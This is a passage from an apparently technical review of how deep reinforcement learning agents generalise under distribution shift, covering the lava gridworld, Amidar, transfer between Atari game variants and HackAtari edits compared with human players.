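With ten possible labels and a limit of 100 guesses per picture, a network that is right about 90% of new pictures can do slightly worse than random guessing. It makes no mistakes on those pictures and 100 on each of the others, so it averages 10 wrong guesses per picture. Random guessing averages 9.

Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent with no memory of its earlier guesses does best by choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. If the network gives one label a 90% probability and divides the rest equally among nine others, the agent should pick the most likely label only half the time, which would cut the average to about 2.6 wrong guesses. Epsilon-greedy play at 1% is much less random than this, and its randomness doesn't depend on how uncertain the network should be. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that general-purpose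 ways of adding randomness can fail badly for that reason.

In one experiment, they trained a PPO agent on 50 mazes and tested it on new ones as it learned. Its test score fell and ended below that of the random policy it started with. PPO is not value-based, so this kind of failure is not limited to Q-networks.

### The lava gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a test of distribution shift small enough to analyse by hand. An agent has to walk from the top left corner of a room to a goal in the top right corner without stepping into lava. It trains on one layout and is then tested on two others. The source code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, contains all three, where A is the agent's starting cell, L is lava and G is the goal:

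```
Training          Test: lava up     Test: lava down
A . L L L . G     A . L L L . G     A . . . . . G
. . . . . . .     . . L L L . .     . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .     . . . . . . .     . . . . . . .
. . . . . . .     . . . . . . .     . . L L L . .
. . L L L . .     . . . . . . .     . . L L L . .
```

The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for reaching the goal and loses 50 for entering lava. The episode ends at the goal, in lava or after 100 steps. In training, the best route dips one row below the upper lava, takes eight steps and returns 42. Walking along the middle row takes ten steps and returns 40. The designers hoped agents would learn this safer route, which works in all three layouts. But nothing in training rewards caution, and the safer route always returns 2 points less.

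Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. A2C learns a policy directly. Both agents received the whole room as a grid of numbers, with a separate code for lava. Leike and colleagues plot the training returns against the maximum but don't give final figures. They say that after some tuning, both algorithms learned to optimise the visible reward "quite well". In the test layouts, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5.

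They give no random baseline, but the layouts are simple enough to calculate one. All the figures in the table except the two agents' scores follow from the layouts and rewards.

| Player | Lava up | Lava down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Always takes the middle row | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Repeats the best training route | −53 | 42 | −5.5 |
| Moves at random | about −67 | about −67 | about −67 |
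| Rainbow | | | −72.5 |
| A2C | | | −78.5 |

Both agents did somewhat worse than random moves, Rainbow by roughly 5 points and A2C by roughly 11. Leike and colleagues used 20 random seeds but report no spread for the test scores, so Rainbow's deficit could easily be noise. When the scores are normalised using the best possible play instead of an expert's, Rainbow gets −0.05 and A2C gets −0.11.

The usual explanation, that the lava moved onto the agents' route, can't account for their scores. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, describe an agent that "runs straight into" the lava because the old best path is blocked. An agent that walks into the lava by the old route loses 53 points, which is better than the random player's average. Random players nearly always end up in the lava too, but they take more steps to get there.

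Getting stuck loses more points than falling into the lava. Leike and colleagues also saw agents bump into the same wall for a whole episode, which returns −100. If all of Rainbow's episodes had ended either in a quick fall or at a wall, about two in five would have ended at a wall. By the end of training, Rainbow's exploration rate was 0.01, the same as in the 18-action example. With four actions instead of 18, a random player is still 100 times as likely as Rainbow to try the one that gets it moving again.

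The agents must also have failed in the layout with the lava at the bottom, where their old route was still open. The worst possible return is −150, for an agent that wanders for 99 steps and then enters the lava. An agent that scored 42 whenever the lava moved down and −150 whenever it moved up would average −54 if the two layouts came up equally often, but both agents scored well below that.

A likely reason is that the lava never moved during training. The same six cells contained lava at every decision, so their inputs to the network were constant and the agent did not need to learn what they meant. Each test layout changes six cells at once, which shifts the sums inside the network by amounts that training never constrained. This may change the ranking of the actions even when the agent is far from the lava.

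Later versions of the test change what it can detect. In the Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift*, a remake of the environment, an agent scores 0 if it falls into lava or runs out of time, and more than 0 if it succeeds. A stuck agent can therefore do worse than a random walk only by the random walk's average score. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) poses the same problem to an agent that observes only its own coordinates. That agent cannot see the shift at first, just as an agent in the corridor cannot see that the exits have been swapped.

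### Amidar, with one thing changed at a time

A gridworld agent has few states to learn from and a very small network. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a full-sized Atari agent on Amidar. They call the agent a DQN, but it had the dueling architecture, Double DQN's loss and prioritised replay, which make it similar to Rainbow. In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid, scores the first time they cross each line segment and dies if they touch any of five enemies. The researchers wrote their own copy of the game, Intervenidar, so that they could change one part of it without changing the rest.

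They sort test states by how an agent could get there:

- On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy from the usual start.
- Off-policy states are within reach from that start, but only for an agent that plays differently.
- Unreachable states obey the rules of the game, but no sequence of moves from the usual start leads to them. An example is an opening board with one segment already filled in.

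Ordinary testing covers only on-policy states, where an agent can do well by repeating what it did in training. With enough exploration, an agent that stored one value per state in a table could also learn every off-policy state without generalising. Only unreachable states are certain to be new to the agent.

To produce off-policy states, Witty and colleagues let a person, a different agent or the agent itself play for 100 to 900 steps. When the agent itself played, it then took 10 or 20 random actions. To produce unreachable states, they made one of five changes before the game began. They also trained a new agent under each change to check how hard the altered game was. The table gives these new agents' scores as a percentage of the original agent's score on the normal game.

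| Change to the opening position | Score of an agent trained with that change |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Start the player in a random place | 90% |
| Fill in one to four line segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

Agents could clearly learn the altered games, except in the last row. The 14% is odd, since fewer enemies should make Amidar easier. It probably reflects a failed training run, so that agent is a poor standard for judging the others.

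The original agent performed badly. In one example, filling in a single segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this left it closer to finishing the level. Filled segments and random starting places hurt its performance most. In these games, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a segment. Its episodes were also shorter and its value estimates less accurate in unreachable states than in off-policy ones.

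An agent that completes no segment in a game scores zero, the lowest possible score, so a random player can't do worse in that game. But Witty and colleagues report no random baseline, and the agent did better in other games, so we don't know whether its average fell below chance. Its behavior does resemble the 18-action example, in which an agent stays put because it keeps ranking a useless action first. The fixed timetable that Intervenidar's enemies follow may be part of the cause. In training, the enemies were in much the same places each time the agent reached a given part of the board, and a new starting place breaks that pattern.

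### Errors in the value estimates

Amidar also allowed a direct check of the estimates themselves. Witty and colleagues define the value estimate error of a state as

$$\text{VEE}(s) = \hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

where $\hat{v}(s)$ is the network's estimate and $v_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent goes on to collect by following its policy. On the normal game, the errors were small and fell about equally on both sides of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated. Even when the agent was about to stand still until it died, the network predicted a better return than it would get.

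The errors were largest where the scores were lowest. Witty and colleagues take this strong correlation as a sign that choosing good actions depends on measuring values correctly. But some of the correlation is arithmetic. If the network predicts 20 on every board, and the agent collects 20 on one and 2 on another, the error rises from 0 to 18 because the return fell by 18. The same correlation would appear if the estimates never changed and something else made the agent play badly. The overestimates do show that failure can't be detected from the network's output.

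Witty and colleagues measured how far the network's last-layer activations on the altered boards were from those on training states. The distances were greatest for the changes that did the most harm. The network therefore represented these boards differently from familiar ones, at least in that layer, but still assigned them values that were too high.

Training on a wider range of states helped, as expected if the agent fails in states that training never covered. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward as the original in all five altered games, and also when it took over from human players. With one enemy moved, its score came close to that of the agent trained on that change. Smaller fully connected layers also helped, but continuing to train until the score stopped improving reduced generalisation slightly, much as in Freeway.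 The benefit of the random openings did not carry over consistently to further learning. When Witty and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps against enemies with new movement rules, the agents with the most varied experience were not reliably the best.

*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) later found the same unresponsive estimates in a driving simulator. It trained an agent with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns from recorded data and deliberately keeps the values of actions missing from that data low. The agent then had to drive through a roundabout with combinations of traffic it had never met. Its Q-values were about the same as in familiar traffic, whether it was about to succeed or fail. Keeping the values of unfamiliar actions low evidently gave little protection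 against unfamiliar states.

Large drops in score are still easy to find when value-based agents face a new environment. In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025), a Double DQN driving agent averaged 762 points in its training environment and 78 in a coastal environment it had never seen. Versions that also learned from human interventions did better, and the best scored 235 on the coast. Without a random driver for comparison, we can't tell whether the plain agent's 78 points are better than chance.

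## Transfer matrices for 72 variants of three Atari games

Farebrother and colleagues tested transfer to nine variants, always from the default game. These tests were too few to show which kinds of change harm transfer, or whether training on another variant would have worked better. Rusu and colleagues used the three best-selling of the same four games, leaving out Hero, and trained agents on every variant of each. They tested nearly all of these agents on every other variant of the same game.

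### The variants and the agents

Each variant combines a few settings, or factors:

| Game | Factors | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Wider cannon, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, fast bombs, invisible invaders (each on or off) | 32 |
| Breakout | Narrower paddle (on or off); standard, Timed or Breakthru rules; normal ball, steerable ball, catchable ball or invisible wall | 24 |
| Freeway | Collisions cost one lane or the whole crossing; four traffic densities; constant or varying speeds | 16 |

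The difficulty switch widens the cannon, narrows the paddle and changes the penalty for collisions. Under Breakthru rules, the ball goes through the bricks instead of bouncing off them. In Timed Breakout, the player has to clear one wall as fast as possible, and the screen shows the seconds instead of the score.

The agents were Rainbow-IQN networks, each trained on one variant for 200 million game frames (about 39 days of continuous play), four times as many as the DQNs had in 2018. For each variant, Rusu and colleagues tried 32 combinations of learning rate, batch size and two update intervals, each with two random seeds, and reported the three best of the 64 runs. They left out dropout and L2 regularisation, which had lowered final scores in the 2018 study. But they shared the intuition that networks close to their random starting weights transfer better, so they included unusually small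 learning rates in the search.

The average scores of these agents, which the study calls variant experts, ranged from 600 to 2,250 points in Space Invaders, 51 to 670 in Breakout, and 26 to 33 in Freeway. Because the scales differ so much, the study reports transfer as a percentage of the target expert's score.

### Analysis of variance and interactions

To find out which factors matter, Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance. This method compares how much scores differ between settings of a factor with how much they differ between agents in identical conditions. The result is the ratio

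$$F = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}} / df_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{residual}} / df_{\text{residual}}}$$

$SS$ is a sum of squared differences, and $df$ (degrees of freedom) is roughly the number of independent comparisons behind it. When the default Freeway agents played the other variants, traffic density had a sum of squares of 2,282.53 with 3 degrees of freedom, and the residual had 15.97 with 32. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives 760.8 and 0.499, and their ratio, $F$, is about 1,524. If density made no difference, $F$ would be around 1.

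In Breakout, the option to steer the ball interacts with the other rules, meaning that its effect on the experts' score depends on them. Steering raised the score from 265 to 420 under standard rules and from 386 to 670 under Breakthru rules, but lowered it from 72 to 56 in Timed Breakout.

Interactions between changes were statistically significant in all three games, both for experts and for agents transferred from the default. Rusu and colleagues conclude that agents transfer badly to variants with several changes because the changes interact strongly, and not only because of their separate effects. Part of the measured interaction may arise because scores cannot fall below zero. The default Space Invaders agent scored 2,168 on its own game, 260 with fast bombs and 106 with the wider cannon. If the two losses added up, it would score −1,802 with both changes. It scored 17, so the measured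 interaction is large.

Fast bombs alone cut the agent's score to 12% of its original value, and the wider cannon alone cut it to 5%. Multiplying these proportions predicts a score of about 13 points with both changes, close to the actual 17. The two changes therefore hardly interact on a proportional scale. But the same method predicts 14 points for invisible invaders combined with the wider cannon, and the agent scored 66.

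The $F$ values are probably also too large, because keeping the three best of 64 runs selects agents with similar scores, which shrinks the residual variance. In the zero-shot analysis, the same default agents presumably supply the scores on every variant, so those scores are not independent. The largest effects would almost certainly remain in a stricter analysis, but small differences in $F$ mean little.

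### Zero-shot transfer from the default game

On 65 of the 69 other variants, the default agents scored below that variant's own expert. Their median score, calculated from the study's full results, was 58% of the expert's in Breakout, 9% in Space Invaders and 3% in Freeway.

All four exceptions are in Timed Breakout. On the plain timed game, the default agent scored 117 and the expert 72. With a steerable ball, they scored 107 and 56. The default agent also outscored the expert on both variants when the paddle was narrower. This good transfer is unsurprising, since the ball and bricks behave as in the standard game.

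The experts' poor scores are harder to understand, and Rusu and colleagues call them their most surprising result. Agents trained from scratch for 10 million steps beat experts trained for 20 times as long, scoring 82 on the plain timed game and 71 with the steerable ball. The transferred agent's scores of 163% and 192% are therefore due at least as much to weak experts as to strong transfer.

In Space Invaders, the difficulty switch had the largest effect on zero-shot scores ($F$ = 319), followed by fast bombs (251) and invisible invaders (208). Zigzagging bombs had no significant effect. The switch only widens the cannon, yet that change alone reduced the agent's score by 95%. An agent trained with a narrow cannon may have learned to let bombs pass at a distance that is unsafe for a wider one.

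In Freeway, traffic density mattered far more than varying speeds (212) or the penalty for collisions (16). This fits the 2018 results, where the DQN scored about half as much as an agent trained on the target variant when only the speeds varied, and almost nothing in denser traffic.

The rules had the largest effect in Breakout (477), but the analysis used raw scores, and the rules also change how easy it is to score. An agent trained from scratch for 10 million steps scores about 7 points under standard rules and 203 under Breakthru rules. The ranking therefore doesn't show that changing the rules disrupts play more than narrowing the paddle.

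The Freeway figures contain a discrepancy. The zero-shot scores listed for the default agent are nearly identical to those of the agent trained on m0d1, and the default agent's column in the transfer matrix is blank. If the scores belong to the m0d1 agent, the 99.9% on m0d1 is not transfer, because the agent was trained on that variant. The other conclusions would probably stand, because the DQN trained on the default in 2018 had similar scores on the three variants that both studies tested.

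### Reading the matrices

Rusu and colleagues then tested each expert on all variants of its own game. Results are missing for six Space Invaders sources and three Freeway sources. The experts for those six Space Invaders variants also have oddly round scores, such as 2,250 and 2,000, so percentages on these targets may be less exact than they look.

The table shows part of the Freeway matrix, which is the easiest to read. Columns are source variants, rows are target variants, and scores are percentages of the target expert's score. Mode 1 has thicker traffic, and mode 4 has varying speeds. The last column is not in the study; it uses constant-action scores from Bellemare and colleagues for the default variant and from Farebrother and colleagues for the rest.

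| Target | From m1d0 | From m1d1 | From m4d0 | From m4d1 | Always up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m0d0 | 49 | 35 | 61 | 59 | 63 |
| m1d0 | 100 | 103 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| m1d1 | 95 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| m4d0 | 39 | 31 | 100 | 101 | 23 |
| m4d1 | 25 | 18 | 99 | 100 | not measured |

Agents transfer almost perfectly between variants that differ only in the difficulty switch, with every available score at least 94% of the expert's. The switch changes how far a collision sends the chicken back, which matters little because a good agent is rarely hit. Between other variants, most scores are below 20% of the expert's, except on the four variants with the thinnest traffic (modes 0 and 4 at either difficulty).

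The matrix is also strongly asymmetric. The agent from m1d0 gets 49% on the default, while the agent listed as the default's gets 1.4% on m1d0. Holding the joystick up gets 63% on the default, more than any of the 12 agents from outside its pair. On m1d0 and m1d1, this constant action also beats every agent from outside that pair. The agents from heavier traffic may therefore have scored on an easy road just by going up often enough, rather than because practice in heavy traffic had prepared them for light traffic, which was the pattern in the invented matrix earlier.

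In Space Invaders, agents transfer well between many variants that differ only in whether the bombs zigzag. With moving shields and fast bombs, for example, the agent trained on zigzagging bombs got 92% on straight ones. However, the agent trained on straight bombs got 46% on zigzagging ones, so even a factor that doesn't significantly affect transfer from the default variant can affect transfer between others. Variants with invisible invaders form a looser group.

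In Space Invaders, 25 pairings of the default with another variant had results in both directions. In 23 of them, the other variant's agent did better on the default than the default agent did on that variant. The agent trained with fast bombs got 59% on the default, while the default agent got 15% with fast bombs. In this game, the lowest score on the default by an agent from a harder variant was 256, above the 156 that Bellemare and colleagues measured for random play.

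In Breakout, transfer worked much better from the default rules to Breakthru than in the other direction. The default agent scored 82% in Breakthru, while the Breakthru agent scored 2.6% in the default game. This is partly because Breakthru is easier to score in, and an agent trained from scratch for 10 million steps already reaches 53% there. The Breakthru agent has also never had to return a ball that bounced off a brick. It scored 6.8 points in the default game, about the same as an agent trained there from scratch for 10 million steps.

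### Choosing a source

The default variant is often a poor source for an agent, although a human player would normally start there. In Space Invaders, it was the best source for only one of the other 31 variants, the one that adds just zigzagging bombs. In Breakout, it was the best source for five of the other 23. The clearest example is Space Invaders m4d1, which has fast bombs and the wider cannon. The default agent scored 17 points there, while the agent trained on m6d1, which also has zigzagging bombs, scored 911.

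Rusu and colleagues compared using the default agent with three ways of choosing a source from the other variants:

- "Random" picks a new expert at random for every game.
- "Top3" picks at random among the three experts that do best on the target.
- "Best" always uses the single best one.

Top3 gave a median above 40% in all three games and beat the default agent in each. Random choice did worse than the default in Breakout, so having many experts does not help unless one can tell which to use. In Space Invaders, the best source gave a median of just over 60%, compared with 9% for the default.

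But top3 and best are not fully zero-shot, because choosing the experts requires testing them on the target. Noise in those tests also favours lucky sources, just as the $\max$ in Q-learning favours overestimated actions. The best-source results are therefore an upper limit on what choosing one source could achieve.

### How much of the transfer is better than chance?

Rusu and colleagues did not measure random play on the variants, so their matrices cannot show which agents did worse than chance. The default agent scored 17 points on Space Invaders m4d1, which appears in the matrix as 1.4%. A random player scores about nine times as many points on the default game. It would surely score less on m4d1, where the cannon is wider and the bombs are faster, but it could lose most of those points and still beat the default agent.

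On two other Space Invaders variants, m1d1 and m9d0, the default Rainbow-IQN agent scored 132 and 148, while the best constant action scored 181 and 175 in the 2018 tests. The comparison is rough, and the difference on m1d1 is well within the variation between runs, but neither result is evidence that anything useful transferred.

The way agents were selected also limits what the matrices can show. The experts in the columns are the runs that scored highest on their own variant. If an agent can overfit to one version of Freeway, as the 2018 curves suggest, those runs may transfer worse than typical ones. Settings were tuned separately for each variant, so a difference between two columns may come from the learning rate as well as from the source. Rusu and colleagues accept the risk of bias from picking the best runs because they consider badly chosen settings a greater danger. They suggest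 that later work use more than two seeds.

The expert scores are an uncertain baseline. The default Space Invaders agent's reported score rose from 2,168 to 33,090 when it trained on the same default game for another 10 million steps (5% more training) with the settings used for fine-tuning. Its original score was therefore far below the best possible.

### Did the newer agents transfer better?

Rusu and colleagues describe "a surprising amount of positive zero-shot transfer" in all three games, whereas the 2018 study presented much the same experiment as a failure to generalise. The newer agent, Rainbow-IQN, and its longer training do not seem to explain the difference, because the raw zero-shot scores are similar on five of the seven target variants the studies share. Rainbow-IQN scored higher on Space Invaders m1d0 (427 against 259) and lower on Breakout's invisible wall (22 against 43).

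Transfer, measured as a percentage of the target-trained agent's score, was lower in the newer study on the Breakout variant and all three Space Invaders variants. On the invisible wall, it fell from 64% to 9%. The main reason is that the target-trained agents improved much more than the transferred ones.

For Freeway and Space Invaders, medians of 3% and 9% support the more pessimistic reading. Rusu and colleagues themselves say that agents trained on the default variant usually do worse than experts and need further training. The more optimistic reading comes mostly from variants that the 2018 study did not include, especially Breakout with other rules, and from counting any score above zero as positive. Still, it is fair to be surprised that a network transfers at all to screens it has never seen.

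### Fine-tuning for 10 million steps

The agents do much better once they can practise on the target variant. Rusu and colleagues trained the default agents on each variant for 10 million steps and compared them with agents trained from scratch for the same time. The table gives median percentages of the expert's score across all variants except the default.

| Game | Default agent, zero-shot | From scratch, 10 million steps | Default agent, fine-tuned for 10 million steps |
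|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 9% | 16% | 64% |
| Breakout | 58% | 38% | 100% |
| Freeway | 3% | 27% | 57% |

The fine-tuned agent beat the agent trained from scratch on 67 of 69 variants. It also matched or beat the full expert on 15 of them, with a twentieth of the expert's training on the target variant. These results don't count the 200 million steps spent on the default game, so they measure weak transfer, but they show that earlier training almost never hindered learning in these games.

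The two exceptions are small. On Breakout m28d1 (Timed, with an invisible wall and the narrower paddle), the fine-tuned agent scored 68 and the scratch agent 75. On Freeway m2d1, the fine-tuned agent scored 0.0 and the scratch agent 0.7. Both count as negative transfer by the definition used here, but the study gives no spread for these scores, so either gap could be noise. The fine-tuned Freeway agent probably had the exploration problem described earlier, since it never crossed the road in the zero-shot test.

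Zero-shot scores are again a poor predictor of how useful a network is as a starting point. On Freeway m1d0, the transferred agent scored 0.4 before fine-tuning and 23.6 afterwards, while the agent trained from scratch reached 5.9. The benefit was much smaller where vehicle speeds vary. On m4d0, the transferred agent already scored 18.3 before fine-tuning and reached 24.6 afterwards, compared with 21.9 for the agent trained from scratch.

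Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned only the default agents, so there is no matrix showing how each source variant affects later learning. Other pairs of variants might still produce clear negative transfer, as some pairs of robot-arm tasks do.

### Training on several variants at once

If no single source works everywhere, one agent could be trained on several variants. In *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Taiga and colleagues trained an agent on multiple modes and difficulties of Atari games, then fine-tuned it on variants it had not seen. With the total amount of pre-training data fixed, agents trained on more variants generalised better. Larger networks were critical as the number of variants grew.

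Variety may help because an agent trained on several traffic densities, for example, can't rely on timing that works at only one. But the study used IMPALA, an actor-critic method that learns a policy directly as well as estimating values, so the result doesn't establish how much a DQN would gain.

Google Research's *Pre-training generalist agents using offline reinforcement learning* (2023) describes training value functions on large, varied collections of recorded play to give later tasks a better starting point than random weights. This approach broadens the training data across tasks in general and does not isolate the effect of adding variants of one game.

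Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, instead built an agent that works out what has changed. It learns a model of its environment and checks how well the model predicts each new task. If adjusting a small set of task-specific numbers restores good predictions, the agent keeps the rest of the model. If not, it adds new variables, for instance to represent a kind of enemy it hasn't encountered before. It then drops variables that don't matter for the current task.

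Yang and colleagues report that this agent adapted with few samples and outperformed earlier methods in several environments, including Atari games. A Q-network has no comparable check because it doesn't predict the next screen.

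## Simplified Atari games on which people improve and trained agents do worse

An agent may score poorly in faster traffic because what it learned doesn't carry over, or because the variant is harder. Farebrother and colleagues and Rusu and colleagues could partly separate these explanations because they also trained agents on the target variants. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, instead made the games easier or changed details that shouldn't matter, such as colours. If people score at least as well on the edited game and a trained agent does much worse, added difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

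Scores collapsed on most of the edited games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the right action in training but aren't what makes it right. This is harder to establish than the collapse in scores, because some of the edits also remove the agent's main source of points.

### Editing the console's memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so researchers can't rewrite the rules directly. But the console keeps a game's current state in memory, which a program can read and overwrite while the game runs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced software that does this.

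In Freeway, for example, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Setting the cells that control movement to the same value makes the cars drive in line. Finding the right cell can take some investigation, since a game may store an object's position twice and ignore changes to one copy.

Some edits, such as removing an enemy, must overwrite the game's memory at every step. Others, such as swapping the maze, happen only when a game starts. A third group changes the rewards but not the screen. By 2025 the collection had more than 224 variants of over 33 games, and Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variants of 17 games.

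### The agents and the measure

Four of the six agents are value-based: DQN; C51, which learns the distribution of possible returns; MDQN, which changes the reward to make training more stable; and i-DQN, which learns a chain of value functions, each serving as the target for the next. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, learn a policy directly. Most of the networks came from public collections, and C51 was available for only 12 of the games.

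Every agent had trained for 200 million frames on only the original game. Blüml and colleagues then had each agent play 30 episodes of each version with sticky actions on and no further learning. The agents took a random action only once in 1,000 steps, so an agent that got stuck was unlikely to free itself by chance. The reported scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, so an agent that scores points in fewer than a quarter of its games gets 0.

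To compare versions, they define the performance change as

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ the score of random play, each on the modified or the original game. For an agent that beat random play on the original, 0 means no change, −100% means that it has fallen to chance, and anything lower means that it does worse than chance.

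Subtracting a separate random score for each version can greatly change the measured loss. One edit to Asterix replaces the player's character with Obelix, and random play then scores 2,063 instead of 219, so points evidently come more easily. DQN's score fell from 10,212 to 3,812, a raw loss of 63%, but the performance change is −82% after subtracting each version's random score.

### DQN's scores compared with chance

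The table gives DQN's results on some of the variants. The last column applies the formula to the study's scores.

| Game and edit | Original game | Edited game | Random play on edited game | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid, new colours | 14,030 | 439 | 1,476 | −108% |
| Boxing, player turned red | 92 | −2 | 1 | −103% |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 | 0 | 0.5 | −102% |
| Bank Heist, two banks replaced by police cars | 1,064 | 0 | 0 | −100% |
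| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 | 19 | 0 | −100% |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 123 | 4 | 1 | −98% |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 | 198 | 8 | −96% |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 | 268 | 0 | −95% |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 126 | −91% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 202 | −90% |
| Asterix, player turned into Obelix | 10,212 | 3,812 | 2,063 | −82% |
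| Space Invaders, shields moved one pixel | 4,173 | 1,314 | 118 | −70% |
| Fishing Derby, fish moved to other sides | 32 | −90 | not measured | |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies kept still | 59,269 | 235,031 | 513 | +300% |

River Raid, in which the player flies a jet up a river and shoots at targets, is the only game where agents clearly did worse than random play. On the recoloured version, DQN's 95% interval runs from 405 to 475, while random play's starts at 1,341. The other four agents tested on it also scored below chance, between 234 and 721. This is negative transfer even by the zero-shot definition. DQN scored less than a third of what random play did, but its performance change of −108% understates how poorly it did because the formula divides by its high original score.

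In the recoloured Boxing game, DQN scored at chance or slightly below it. A Boxing score is the player's punches minus the opponent's, on a scale that runs to 100. All six agents ended between −7 and −1, below the score of about +1 that random play gets.

The Freeway, Bank Heist and Kangaroo agents fell to chance level. Random play scores about zero in these variants, so the agents could hardly have scored lower. The Seaquest agent's average is above chance, but its interval runs from 0 to 717. In Frostbite, Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Asterix, the agents lost most of their score but still did better than random play.

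Fishing Derby has no random score for comparison. The first player to catch 99 points' worth of fish wins, so a score of −90 is close to the worst possible defeat. The edited game was still winnable, since i-DQN scored 20 on it and IMPALA scored 27.

DQN's raw score fell on 27 of the 32 variants. Scores for random play are available for 30 of the 32, and DQN scored clearly below random play only in River Raid. DQN therefore often lost much of its score in these tests but rarely played worse than chance.

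Bowling shows how easily the measure can mislead. DQN's raw score rose from 34 on the original game to 41 on a variant with only two pins standing, but random play scored 90 on that variant, apparently because two pins are easy to knock down. The study gives random play 63 points on the original game, whereas an older reference value is 23. The 63 has the same interval as PPO's score on another Bowling variant, so it may be a copying error. DQN's performance change is −70% when calculated with 63 and about −555% with 23.

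### Edits that helped, and differences between agents

In the shooting game Star Gunner, enemies that stay still are easier to hit, and on this variant DQN's score quadrupled, MDQN's tripled and IMPALA's rose fivefold. An agent can evidently benefit from an easier game when its old behaviour still earns points. But PPO's score on the same variant fell from 29,288 to 4,244. In Asterix, where DQN's score fell, C51's rose from 7,766 to 81,812 and IMPALA's from 3,543 to 240,218.

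The smallest change moves the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels. The game's picture is 160 pixels wide and DQN's input is 84, so the shields move by about 1.6 pixels in the input. Among the value-based agents, DQN kept 11% of its raw score, MDQN 13% and i-DQN 32%, while IMPALA kept 72% and PPO 82%. IMPALA also had the highest score before the change, so higher starting scores do not explain the value-based agents' larger losses.

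Value estimates don't seem to explain this, because the pattern doesn't hold elsewhere. In Fishing Derby, the value-based i-DQN kept winning, while PPO scored −98. Every agent that played the recoloured River Raid failed.

IMPALA was the most robust of the six agents. Its average score over all the edited games stayed above that of human experts, but the experts had played the original games, so edits that make points easier to earn raise its average relative to theirs. Its scores still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games used for the human comparison, and it scored 0 in Kangaroo, Seaquest, Bank Heist and Frostbite.

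Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA benefits from gathering data with many parallel players, correcting for data from older policies, and updating its policy more smoothly, but they did not test any of these explanations. IMPALA's advantage could instead come from its network, which is larger than DQN's. PPO uses the same network as DQN according to the study's main text, but an IMPALA-style network according to its appendix. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain IMPALA's advantage.

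### The human comparison

For 15 of the games, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and gave each person one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the edited version for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to its appendix, 160 people finished, and excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems left 128, or between eight and nine per game.

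| Game and edit | People, original | People, edited | DQN, original | DQN, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 460 | 2,431 | 9,669 | 19 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 | 12,192 | 5,916 | 268 |
| River Raid, firing restricted | 2,407 | 13,223 | 14,030 | 757 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 | 7,540 | 5,431 | 198 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 | 35.8 | 27 | 0 |
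| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 | 287 | 4,173 | 475 |
| Bank Heist, two banks replaced by police cars | 269 | 242 | 1,064 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 | 674 | 4,232 | 602 |

People's average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The Bank Heist edit raises the reward for each robbery but adds police cars that chase the player, so it isn't really a simplification. The researchers suspect that people did worse at Ms. Pac-Man because they were tired or had learned routes for one maze that they couldn't use in another. If people had memorised routes, they were overfitting too, but their score fell by about a third, compared with 86% for DQN.

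DQN outscored these players in 14 of the 15 original games, but they outscored DQN in 13 of the edited versions. DQN still scored higher in the other two, Space Invaders and Star Gunner, because its lead in the originals had been so large.

The comparison favours people in several ways. Everyone played the edited game last, after up to half an hour of practice, so some of the improvement may come from the extra experience. People could also keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were frozen. The researchers' sample instruction page also told players that all the cars had stopped. Still, people had only 15 minutes, or about 54,000 frames, to learn about the edited games, far less than the 10 million steps that Rusu and colleagues gave their agents for fine-tuning.

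Many of the averages are imprecise because so few people played each game. The gains are clearest in Kangaroo, Seaquest, River Raid, Freeway, Asterix and Bowling, where the intervals for the original and edited versions don't overlap. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the intervals overlap almost completely.

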